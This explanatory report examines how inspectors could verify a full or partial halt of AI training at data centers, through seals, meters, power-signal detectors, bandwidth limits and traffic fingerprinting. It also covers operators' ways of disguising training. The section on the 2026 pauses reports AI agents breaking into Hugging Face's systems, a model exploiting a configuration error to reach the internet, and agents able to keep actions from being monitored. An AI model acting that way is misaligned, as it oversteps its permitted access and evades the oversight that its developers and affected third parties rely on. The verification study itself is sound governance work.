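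An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a large training run might use 40 percent of that. At that rate, all 100,000 chips together would perform 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second and would reach the draft agreement's limit of 10²⁴ operations in 6.9 hours. They would reach 10²⁵ operations, about what it took to train the most powerful models of 2024, in 2.9 days, and 10²⁶ in 29 days.

Simply adding the full restart time is slightly too generous to the verifier, because the first chips can start work while electricians are still reconnecting the rest. Let *R* be the time to restart the whole site and *W* the time the whole site would need for the work. If chips come back at a steady rate, they lose only half of *R* on average, and the operator finishes after:

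*W* + *R*/2

This holds if *W* is at least *R*/2. A shorter run finishes while electricians are still at work. At time *t*, a share *t*/*R* of the chips is running, and the work done so far equals what the whole site would do in a time of *t*²/(2*R*). The run finishes when this equals *W*, at *t* = √(2*RW*).

Ten teams of electricians could refit the links at the example site in ten hours. With *R* = 10 hours, the operator would need about 12 hours to perform 10²⁴ operations, 3.1 days for 10²⁵ and 29.1 days for 10²⁶. The table compares these times with assumed detection and response times for four ways of watching the site.

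| How the verifier watches | Longest unobserved interval | Time to detect | Time to respond | Total | Largest run that could finish first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly visits, seals checked in a laboratory | 30 days | 5 days | 7 days | 42 days | 10²⁶ |
| Weekly visits, seals checked on the spot | 7 days | 1 day | 7 days | 15 days | 10²⁵ |
| Hourly signals from seals and meters, inspectors a day away | 1 hour | 1 day | 1 day | 2 days | 10²⁴ |
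| Hourly signals and resident inspectors | 1 hour | 1 hour | 8 hours | 10 hours | none of the three |

Monthly visits would therefore be too rare even for a run of 10²⁶ operations. Enforcing the draft agreement's limit would require inspectors on site and an agreed response within hours. Consistent with this, Scher and colleagues propose giving inspectors ongoing physical access to the chips at first.

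These conclusions depend on how fast the chips run. Scher and colleagues assume a rate about 2.5 times as fast. At that speed, the operator could finish 10²⁴ operations in 7.5 hours, 10²⁵ in 1.4 days and 10²⁶ in 11.8 days. Each of the last three arrangements in the table would then fail to stop a size of run that it barely stops at the slower rate. A cautious verifier should use the fastest plausible rate.

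The operator might also have less work left than the verifier thinks. If it had saved a model 90 percent of the way through a run of 10²⁶ operations when the halt began, it could finish the rest in 2.9 days. Records from before the halt would help the verifier estimate how much work is left, but they may be unreliable because the operator wrote them.

The condition also assumes that evidence of a restart lasts until the next check. Without seals or cameras, an operator could repeatedly run some chips between visits and disconnect them before each visit. Even if the intervals were short, the work would add up. Seals prevent this by leaving lasting evidence of the first opening.

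### Making a restart slower

The verifier can also meet the condition by making the halt harder to undo. Refitting all 75,000 power cords at a minute each would take 50 workers about 25 hours. If the operator had removed each server's chip board, reinstalling the boards at an hour each would take 50 workers about 250 hours, or ten days around the clock. The table uses these times and adds three days for delivery if the boards are stored elsewhere.

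| How the operator disabled the chips | Time to restart the whole site | Time to finish 10²⁴ operations | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opened the switches | minutes | 7 hours | 2.9 days | 29 days |
| Removed links at the distribution units | 10 hours | 12 hours | 3.1 days | 29 days |
| Removed every power cord | 25 hours | 19 hours | 3.4 days | 29 days |
| Removed the boards, kept on site | 10 days | 2.5 days | 7.8 days | 34 days |
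| Moved the boards to a store elsewhere | 13 days | 5.5 days | 10.8 days | 37 days |
| Destroyed the chips | until the operator gets new ones | – | – | – |

Removing the boards makes the greatest difference to short runs. A run of 10²⁴ operations would take five times as long as it would with the links removed, while one of 10²⁶ would take only 17 percent longer. Even at the faster speed, the operator would need 37 hours for 10²⁴ operations, 4.9 days for 10²⁵ and 16.8 days for 10²⁶. Those times are long enough for the last three ways of watching the site to catch the runs they would otherwise miss.

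A government in a hurry could bring in 500 technicians, who might reinstall the boards in about a day if that many people could work in the halls at once. The estimates leave out reconnecting the network, replacing failed parts and testing the cluster, all of which would delay a restart. The verifier shouldn't rely on these delays, since it can't measure them beforehand.

Storing the boards somewhere the operator doesn't control gives the verifier more protection. If they are in another of the operator's buildings, they may be only a short drive from the site, and the verifier has two places to watch. If they were in a third country, or behind locks that both governments had to open, the operator would have to take them openly by force. Some of the 12,500 boards could disappear during the move, so inspectors would have to tag each board, seal the crates and count the boards again on arrival.

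Destroying the chips makes the halt last longest, but it also costs the most. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025, so the chips at the example site would be worth about $3.1 billion. A government that expects the halt to end in a few years will prefer to store them.

None of these steps delays a small restart much. Fifty workers could reinstall the 125 boards that hold 1,000 chips in two and a half hours. Those chips would then need 29 days to reach 10²⁴ operations, or 12 days at the faster speed. The computing time protects the verifier more than the restart time does, so the verifier has to make sure that its devices would detect 1,000 running chips within days. A restart of the whole site would be much easier to detect, because its electricity use would jump by tens of megawatts.

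### Alarms that turn out to be nothing

If each of the 200 cabinets has an active seal, and each seal gives a false alarm once in ten years, the verifier will get 20 false alarms a year, or one every 18 days. Treating each one as a violation would soon wreck the agreement. Ignoring them would be worse, since a real restart might set off the same alarm.

When the IAEA finds an anomaly, such as a broken seal, it checks the nuclear material again before concluding that somebody has removed any. At a halted data center, an inspector could test the circuit behind the broken seal for voltage and look for a refitted link. A dead circuit would show that the chips are off now, but they might have run earlier, so the inspector should also check the camera pictures and meter readings for the whole period since the last inspection. If those records have a gap too, the verifier can't certify that period.

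Alarms from two devices on the same cabinet are much stronger evidence than an alarm from one. If the current meter at each cabinet also gives a false alarm once in ten years, a cabinet's seal and meter would give false alarms within a day of each other about once in 90 years across the whole site. This assumes that their failures are unrelated, but a flood or a power cut could trigger dozens of devices at once. The verifier could investigate every alarm quietly and make a formal accusation only when a second device or an inspector confirms the alarm.

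Some seals will also break for innocent reasons. Firefighters may have to cut one, or a worker may knock one off by accident. The IAEA's rules require notice to the agency by the fastest available means when a seal has been broken or may have to be. A halt could use the same rule with a one-hour deadline. An operator could abuse the rule by inventing emergencies, so a site that keeps reporting them should get more visits.

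### Secrecy and cost

A data center holds trade secrets and sometimes military ones, so its operator will not want a rival's cameras inside. Monitoring a halted site puts these secrets at less risk than monitoring a working one. A verifier learns nothing about a model from a meter that reads zero, and a camera can face a row of electrical cabinets without showing the servers. Once the verifier has copied the records the agreement entitles it to, the operator could also remove or encrypt its storage drives before the halt.

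Data leaving the site is a harder issue. The IAEA encrypts data so that only its own authorized staff can read it, but an operator might fear that an encrypted message contains more than a meter reading. The verifier could instead sign its messages without encrypting them, so that the operator could read them but could not alter them undetected.

Watching a large site costs little compared with the value of its chips. If each inspector costs $200,000 a year, a resident team of ten costs $2 million a year, less than 0.1 percent of the value of the chips at the example site. At a site with 1,000 chips worth about $31 million in total, the same team would cost more than 6 percent of the chips' value every year.

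Staffing is a bigger obstacle if the chips are spread out. Housing the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips in sites as large as the example site would take 202 sites and about 2,000 resident inspectors. With 1,000 chips per site, it would take about 200,000 inspectors, and the IAEA had 280 in 2021. A verifier that wants inspectors on site at all hours therefore has a strong reason to move chips into a few large facilities first, and would have to rely on remote signals elsewhere.

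### Protecting the verifier's own equipment

The verifier's cameras, meters and active seals contain software and secret keys and stay in the operator's building for months. Someone who altered a camera or extracted its key might be able to send false pictures that looked genuine.

The IAEA has experts look for weaknesses in a device before approving it for use. The device must also reveal any tampering and sign its data. If somebody compromises a component that the device's security depends on, the IAEA can no longer use its data to reach independent conclusions. During a halt on AI computing, a weakness in one widely used type of meter could therefore cast doubt on certificates for hundreds of sites.

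Devices also break down, and a broken camera can be hard to tell from one filming a quiet room, so IAEA equipment regularly reports whether it is working properly. The verifier should treat a missing report as an alarm. If reports come once an hour, the site could go unobserved for an hour, or longer if nobody acts on a missing report. An operator could still cut the power to every camera and blame a fault, so the devices need their own batteries, and inspectors need to be close enough to take over the watch.

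The operator has to trust that a foreign sensor is not a listening device. The verifier could bring three identical sensors and let the operator choose one to install and another to take apart. The operator would then have good evidence that the installed sensor contains nothing unexpected, but it would also learn exactly how the sensor works, so the design must stay secure even when the operator knows everything about it except the key. Under the draft agreement, American and Chinese inspectors could also install separate sensors on the same cable. That would double the cost of the equipment, but neither government would have to rely on the other's readings.

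## Checking a halt when some machines must keep running

A verifier can certify that a site is fully shut down with voltage tests and sensitive meters, because the expected reading is zero. But many operators will not want to stop everything. The pauses that OpenAI and Anthropic announced in August and September 2026 stopped only some kinds of work, so a verifier could not have checked them by cutting the power.

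### The 2026 pauses

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents when the agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then did no reinforcement learning (RL) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). In RL, a model attempts tasks, and a training program adjusts the model's parameters to favor the attempts that score well. OpenAI also stopped research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools that reach the internet, and reviewed each run before letting it resume.

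According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company kept its largest planned RL run on hold until August 28 but continued training and evaluating models on a smaller scale. On September 1, it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

A second pause began in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*. It resumed RL and internal use on October 1, 11 days after the pause began, according to a statement in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Some chips were probably still running AI models during those 11 days, because OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments before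 training resumed. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* states that the company used its strongest models for these tests.

Anthropic's pause followed tests in which its models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. According to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 31, 2026), Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models and, for several weeks, its higher-risk RL environments (sets of tasks together with the programs that score them). By the end of August, the outside evaluations and most RL had resumed, but some high-risk environments were still paused.

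None of these accounts mentions an outsider checking that the work had stopped. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organizations, examined OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot review, but the review was about security and did not test whether training had paused. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), they found several vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had patched the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. Anthropic planned to work with METR on a review of its own incidents.

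A company that pauses voluntarily may not need a verifier, but a competitor or foreign government asked to pause in return would want one. Anthropic wrote that coordinated pacing across the industry should be verifiable.

A verifier would have had trouble checking the terms of these pauses, because a verifier cannot tell from a chip's power use whether a company intends to release the model it is training or considers a set of tasks high-risk. Operators and verifiers would first have to restate such a pause in terms that inspectors can measure, such as the number of chips in use, the kind of calculation they do and how fast data can move between them.

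### What replaces "off" as the test

In a partial halt, the operator can declare every kind of work that its chips will do, and the agreement can treat anything else as a breach. The verifier must then check whether the chips do only the declared work. Measuring total energy alone is not enough, because the same total could include a large amount of hidden computation. But power also rises and falls from moment to moment in a pattern that depends on the work.

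A training step has three parts. In the forward pass, the model processes a batch of data. In the backward pass, the program works out how to adjust each parameter to improve the result. In the optimizer update, it makes those adjustments. During the update, the chip mostly moves data in and out of memory and does little arithmetic, so it briefly draws less power. Inference uses only the forward pass.

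### Recognizing training by its electrical pattern

This difference is large enough to identify ordinary training by measuring the current in a power cable. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe around the power cables of one NVIDIA H200, a successor to the H100. They made 930 five-second recordings at ten million samples a second. The recordings covered 17 language models, each doing inference and three forms of training, along with 25 non-AI workloads.

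Their detector is a random forest, a program that combines the results of many simple decision trees. It first checks whether a recording shows AI work and, if so, whether that work is training or inference. When the researchers tested it on models absent from its training data, it labeled 97 percent of recordings correctly. It worked nearly as well when they kept only one sample in 256, so a verifier could probably use cheaper equipment.

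If the detector were also 97 percent accurate at the example site, and a verifier took one recording from each of the 100,000 chips, about 3,000 chips would be mislabeled. Taking more recordings would help only if the detector did not keep making the same mistake on the same kind of work. Every training recording in the study contained at least one complete optimizer update, which a verifier might not capture in five seconds.

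Gargiulo and Kulp then disguised training as inference in four ways, which slowed the training by 28 to 69 percent. They tested each disguise on a detector trained on the other three. The detector caught at least 99 percent of the training under three of the disguises, but only 48 to 88 percent under the fourth, a diluted form of low-rank adaptation (LoRA). LoRA is a kind of training that changes only a small fraction of a model's parameters. Adding a rule based on the dip in power during the optimizer update raised the detection rate for this disguise to at least 98 percent.

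The additional rule is encouraging, but the researchers added it after seeing where the detector failed. They found that unfamiliar disguises hurt the detector's performance more than unfamiliar models did. A state trying to hide training would look for disguises the verifier had not seen.

Robi Rahman and Sabiha Tajdari reached a similar result in 2026 with telemetry, a chip's own readings of its power, temperature and activity. According to Gargiulo and Kulp, Rahman and Tajdari's detector averaged about 98 percent accuracy across 20 kinds of evasion but caught the hardest kind, again diluted LoRA, only 43 percent of the time. Telemetry costs almost nothing to collect and needs no new hardware, but like a job log, it passes through the operator's software.

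### Comparing a chip with recordings of permitted work

A verifier can learn what permitted work looks like and flag everything else, so it doesn't have to anticipate every disguise. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested this on one H200 with a similar probe. He recorded the chip's supply current for 23.4 hours while it ran a small language model with 168 million parameters. The permitted activities were reading prompts, generating text and idling.

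The check uses two sets of recordings of permitted work. A program learns the normal patterns from one set and gives each new five-second period a score for how unusual it is. Kimpson set the threshold so that 5 percent of the periods in the other set scored above it. The monitor raises an alarm when three of five consecutive periods, each starting one second after the last, score above the threshold.

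On the test day, Kimpson hid 192 episodes of training among permitted inference. He left out four that the recording had cut short. The monitor detected all of the other 188, which lasted from 5 seconds to 4 minutes, although it had been given no examples of training. The median delay before an alarm was 3 seconds, excluding 47 episodes that began while an earlier alarm was still on.

The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. But the chip was idle for nearly all of that time and generated text for only 29 minutes, which is too little data to rule out as many as six false alarms an hour during real inference.

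Even the lower rate would overwhelm inspectors at a large site. If each of 100,000 chips had its own monitor and each monitor gave a false alarm every 8.8 hours, the verifier would receive about 11,400 false alarms an hour. But the verifier does not need to respond in 3 seconds, because a thousand chips would need about 12 days to reach the draft agreement's limit. It could ignore single alarms and investigate only when many connected chips showed unusual activity for several hours. Nobody has measured how many false alarms this would leave, or how much hidden training it would miss.

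An alarm from this monitor means only that the work was undeclared, and non-AI calculations set it off almost continuously. Because the operator might have an innocent explanation, such as new software, inspectors would have to treat an alarm as a reason to investigate, as they would a broken seal.

### When the reference recordings are wrong

The operator controls the chip while the verifier records the permitted work, and mistakes or cheating during this recording can ruin the check. Kimpson distinguishes loud failures, in which the monitor raises alarms about permitted work, from silent ones, in which it misses training without raising an alarm.

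When he left idling and prompt-reading out of both the recordings the program learned from and those used to set the alarm threshold, the monitor sounded an alarm for 99.97 percent of the chip's idle time. A verifier would notice this at once. He then added idling to the threshold recordings only. The program rated idling as so unusual that the threshold rose above the level training reached. The monitor missed all 188 training episodes and raised no alarm on permitted work.

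An operator could deliberately make the monitor fail silently by running training while the threshold recordings are being made. In one test, the monitor stopped detecting the best-disguised training once about 5 percent of those recordings contained training. Kimpson compares the problem to checking nuclear warheads against a template, where inspectors must be sure that the template came from a real warhead.

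He recommends several precautions:

- Inspectors should witness the recordings under conditions in which the operator cannot run training.
- They should record on several days. When Kimpson used about four minutes of recordings from a single run, the check wrongly flagged 29 percent of the same work on other days.
- They should test the monitor with work that they know to be training. In the test with the raised threshold, the faulty monitor flagged only 0.17 percent of openly run training, so this would have exposed the problem.
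- The test work should include disguised training. When training made up 5 percent of the threshold recordings, the monitor still caught openly run training and missed only the disguised kind.

These precautions are practical for a service that runs a few stable models. They would be much harder to apply in a research cluster like OpenAI's during its pauses, where staff kept changing the work. Every new kind of permitted work needs new recordings, and Kimpson did not test how the effort grows as the list of permitted work gets longer. He also did not test the monitor against operators who adapt their disguises to it, or with one probe shared by several chips.

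### Detecting the rhythm of a whole site

A verifier would need far fewer sensors if it could recognize training from a site's main power supply. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate together and then exchange results, about once a second. They draw more power while calculating than while communicating, so the site's power use rises and falls in a steady rhythm. Inference for many users doesn't have this rhythm, because requests start and finish at different times.

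Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, designed a program to find this rhythm. The rhythm drifts as chips heat up or network links slow down, so the program has to follow it. It divides five minutes of meter readings into 36 overlapping pieces and measures how strongly each frequency stands out in each piece. It then looks for the path through the frequencies with the highest score:

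*V* = (1/*N*) × (Σ*L* − *λ* × Σ|Δ*k*|)

*N* is the number of pieces. *L* is how far the chosen frequency stands out from the typical level, on a logarithmic scale, and |Δ*k*| is the size of the change in frequency from one piece to the next. The penalty *λ* favors a rhythm that drifts slowly over one that jumps. If *V* exceeds a threshold, the program reports training.

In simulations, the program detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs from five minutes of readings, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. This required a meter that took at least two readings a second and averaged each over no more than half a second. With a one-second average, the detection rate fell to 32 percent because the longer average smoothed out the rhythm. A meter that only adds up energy is therefore enough to check a full shutdown but not to use this method.

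Of the eight kinds of evasion the researchers tested, only one was effective. It makes the amount of work in each training step very irregular, and its strongest form hid 73 percent of five-minute periods. When the researchers combined the evidence over a day and lowered the false-alarm rate to 0.1 percent per run, the program still missed 13 percent of these runs. For nearly all of those, watching longer would not have helped.

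This evasion makes training less efficient. In an experiment with a small language model, an operator would have needed 93 percent more computation to get the same result. If the same held for a large model, a 29-day run at the example site would take about 56 days. That would give the verifier more time, but a determined state might accept the delay.

The detector is designed to catch violations that use much of a site's computing power. In the main simulations, the prohibited run used 90 percent of that power, and in the tests of evasion it used at least 20 percent. The simulated sites that counted as compliant also included four small training runs, each using about 1.25 percent, so the researchers set the threshold to ignore runs of that size. At the example site, 1.25 percent is 1,250 chips, more than enough to breach the draft agreement.

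If some training is allowed, the program could detect it without showing whether it is the permitted run or a larger, prohibited one. This would have been a problem during OpenAI's August pause. Other equipment can also produce a rhythm, including a GPU's power controls and computers that process requests in regular batches. Batteries between the chips and the meter could smooth the rhythm away, so the verifier would have to meter the chips' side of any battery or the battery itself.

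The researchers based their simulated power use on a published model of AI training and their own model of inference. They had no measurements from a real multi-GPU site to test the simulation against.

| Method | Evidence | Main result | Weakest result under disguise |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chip's own telemetry (Rahman and Tajdari) | nine GPU types | 98% accuracy | 43% of training caught |
| Current, compared with examples of training (Gargiulo and Kulp) | one H200, 17 models | 97% accuracy | 48–88% caught, or at least 98% with an additional rule |
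| Current, compared with permitted work (Kimpson) | one H200, one small model | all 188 hidden episodes caught | no misses with good recordings, all missed with bad ones |
| Rhythm of a site's power (Kimpson and colleagues) | simulation | at least 96% of five-minute periods caught | 27% of periods, 87% of day-long runs |

None of these studies tested RL, the kind of work that OpenAI and Anthropic paused. The two H200 studies used forms of training in which the chip repeats the same short steps. In RL, a model may spend most of its time producing attempts, which is inference, and update its parameters only occasionally, so RL could look much more like permitted work. It could also repeat more slowly than the 0.3 to 1.7 cycles a second that Kimpson and colleagues searched for.

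### Slowing the links between groups of chips

A verifier can also restrict what the chips can do, so that it doesn't have to infer what they are doing. Large training runs have to move far more data between chips than text inference does. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a site into groups of, for example, 128 chips. Connections inside each group would stay fast, but the link to everything else would be too slow to carry much more than text.

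A group of chips needs far less bandwidth to send out the text it generates than to train a model jointly with other groups. If each chip produces 2,000 tokens (short pieces of text) a second, at four bytes per token, the whole group needs to send about 1 MB a second. To train a model with 100 billion parameters across several groups, each group would have to send an adjustment for every parameter after each step. At two bytes per adjustment, that is 200 GB, which would take more than two days over a link that carries 1 MB a second. In ordinary training, chips exchange such data about once a second.

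Cankaya and colleagues note that AI services often add about 200 bytes of formatting to each token they send to a user. If the limit left room for this formatting, the link would be about 50 times as fast and the exchange would take about an hour. A limit that is safe today might also become too high as methods of training with less frequent exchanges improve. The verifier should therefore set the limit as low as the permitted service can tolerate and review it regularly.

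This method should also work against RL spread over many groups, because each group would need a fresh copy of the model's parameters after every update. It needs no access to the operator's code. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could implement it with minor changes to existing technology. Inspectors would have to make sure that the slow link was a physical device under the verifier's control, since the operator could change a setting on its own network switch. They would also have to remove or seal every other connection between groups, and the example site would have about 780 groups.

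Limiting the bandwidth of a chip group's external links does not stop the group from training a model on its own. At the rate that Scher and colleagues assume, 128 chips would perform 10²⁴ operations in about three months and 10²⁶ in about 25 years. Bandwidth limits are therefore very effective against frontier training and moderately effective against the much smaller runs that the draft agreement prohibits. They suit text services best, since images and video need faster links.

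### Recording everything that enters and leaves

In the design by Cankaya and colleagues, each fingerprint of the traffic entering or leaving a site is a hash, a short code calculated from the data. Anyone with the original data can recalculate the code, but it is impractical to find different data that gives the same one. The verifier would keep the hashes, and the operator would keep the data.

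Later, the verifier could choose some of the hashes and require the operator to provide the matching data in a secure facility. Computers there would rerun the declared work and check that it produces the same results, without showing the data to the verifier. The operator could not substitute different data, because its hash would not match.

As with servers, the verifier can check a random sample. If a share *p* of the records is false, the chance that *k* random checks find at least one of them is:

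1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

With 3,200 checks, the verifier has a 96 percent chance of detecting false reports that make up 0.1 percent of the records. The number of checks needed does not depend on how much traffic the site produces.

The main weakness is that an operator could hide information in the answers the site sends to its users. Language models choose among likely words partly at random, and small differences between machines mean that a rerun does not always match exactly. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this leaves room for about 0.1 bits of hidden information per token. A site with 200,000 busy GPUs could then leak about 40 million bits a second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. The example site, with half as many chips, would need four to five days. Software that gives exactly the same answer every time would remove most of the room for hidden information,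 and some developers have begun to release it.

Fingerprinting also cannot stop an operator from secretly training a model and keeping it inside the building until the agreement ends. The researchers suggest that similar devices on the links inside the site could record the data that chips exchange during a calculation. Their proposal is still a design, and nobody has tested it on a real data center.

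### How much assurance a partial halt gives up

At a fully shut site, any server that still has power is a violation. If some machines keep running, the verifier also needs a complete list of permitted work, genuine reference recordings, and a detector that can recognize prohibited work even when it is disguised in unfamiliar ways. A failure in any of these could hide a violation.

Based on the evidence available in late 2026, workload recognition is good enough to help inspectors decide where to look but too weak to certify that a large site has done no training. The published results come from single chips and simulations. An alarm that lasts for hours would be a good reason to send inspectors. The absence of an alarm is much weaker evidence, because a failed monitor might not raise one either.

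Bandwidth limits and fingerprinting are more reliable in principle, because they depend less on guessing what the operator is doing. But as with a power disconnection, inspectors must show that no other connection exists. Using both would be stronger than using either alone, since one slows large training runs and the other makes it hard to take the results away.

Assurance falls most when permitted and halted machines share rooms. Suppose 10,000 of the 100,000 chips at the example site keep serving users and the operator spreads them across all the halls. Every distribution unit then stays live, so inspectors have to check the other 11,250 servers one by one or by sampling. The permitted chips draw about 10 MW, and a 5 percent variation in that load could power 500 more.

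### Moving the permitted machines to their own building

The verifier can avoid much of this difficulty by having the operator separate the permitted chips from the rest before the halt begins. If all 10,000 permitted chips at the example site were on ten of the 100 pairs of distribution units, electricians could disconnect the other 90 pairs, and inspectors could check the 90,000 chips they supplied as they would at a fully shut site.

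A separate hall may be enough for the halted machines, but a separate building is better. In a shared building, somebody could run a cable from a live circuit to a halted rack, and normal variation in the live hall's power use could hide the extra draw. A cable between buildings has to cross open ground or go under it, which makes it harder to install unnoticed. The halted building would also have its own main supply, with a small and predictable residual load.

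The permitted building still needs monitoring, but how much depends on how many chips it holds. If it holds few enough, they could not complete a prohibited run even if they did nothing else for the whole period. The largest safe number is:

number of chips = limit on operations ÷ (operations per second per chip × length of the period)

The table uses the rate that Scher and colleagues assume, about 10¹⁵ operations a second for each chip.

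| Size of run the halt should prevent | 30-day certificate | 90-day certificate | One-year certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ operations | 390 chips | 130 chips | 32 chips |
| 10²⁵ operations | 3,900 chips | 1,300 chips | 320 chips |
| 10²⁶ operations | 39,000 chips | 13,000 chips | 3,200 chips |

Below these numbers, the verifier only has to count the chips, keep others from being added and check that they are not working with chips elsewhere, without needing to recognize what they are computing. If the halt is meant to prevent runs of 10²⁶ operations, the 10,000 permitted chips in the example are within the limit for a 30-day or 90-day certificate. Keeping them separate from other chips would then give nearly as much assurance as a full shutdown. The limit would have to be lower if the operator had saved a partly completed run before the halt.

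Under the draft agreement, 10,000 chips are far too many, because they could reach the limit for training a new model, 10²⁴ operations, in 28 hours. The operator could divide them into groups of 128, with only slow links between groups. In 30 days, each group could do about 3.3 × 10²³ operations. That is a third of the limit for a new model but more than three times the limit for further training of an existing one, so the verifier would still need workload recognition or reruns of declared work. To stay below the lower limit for 30 days, a group could have at most about 39 chips, and some large models may not run efficiently on so few.

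Moving 1,250 servers to a separate building takes time, and the new building needs power, cooling and network connections. Inspectors would have to track the chips during the move and watch for any moved later, since the permitted building would be a convenient place to use chips taken from the halted one. An operator that already keeps its public service apart from its research clusters would find the change much easier.

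This approach suits a pause on the largest training runs. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI trained its Astra model on more than 100,000 GPUs. If a company promised to delay such a run but moved 10,000 chips to another building for smaller experiments, those chips would need at least ten times as long to do the same work. A verifier could confirm the pause for several weeks by counting chips and checking that all but the permitted 10,000 had no power. Counting chips would not confirm a promise to stop only reinforcement learning, or only work on models intended for release, because the permitted chips could do either on a smaller scale.
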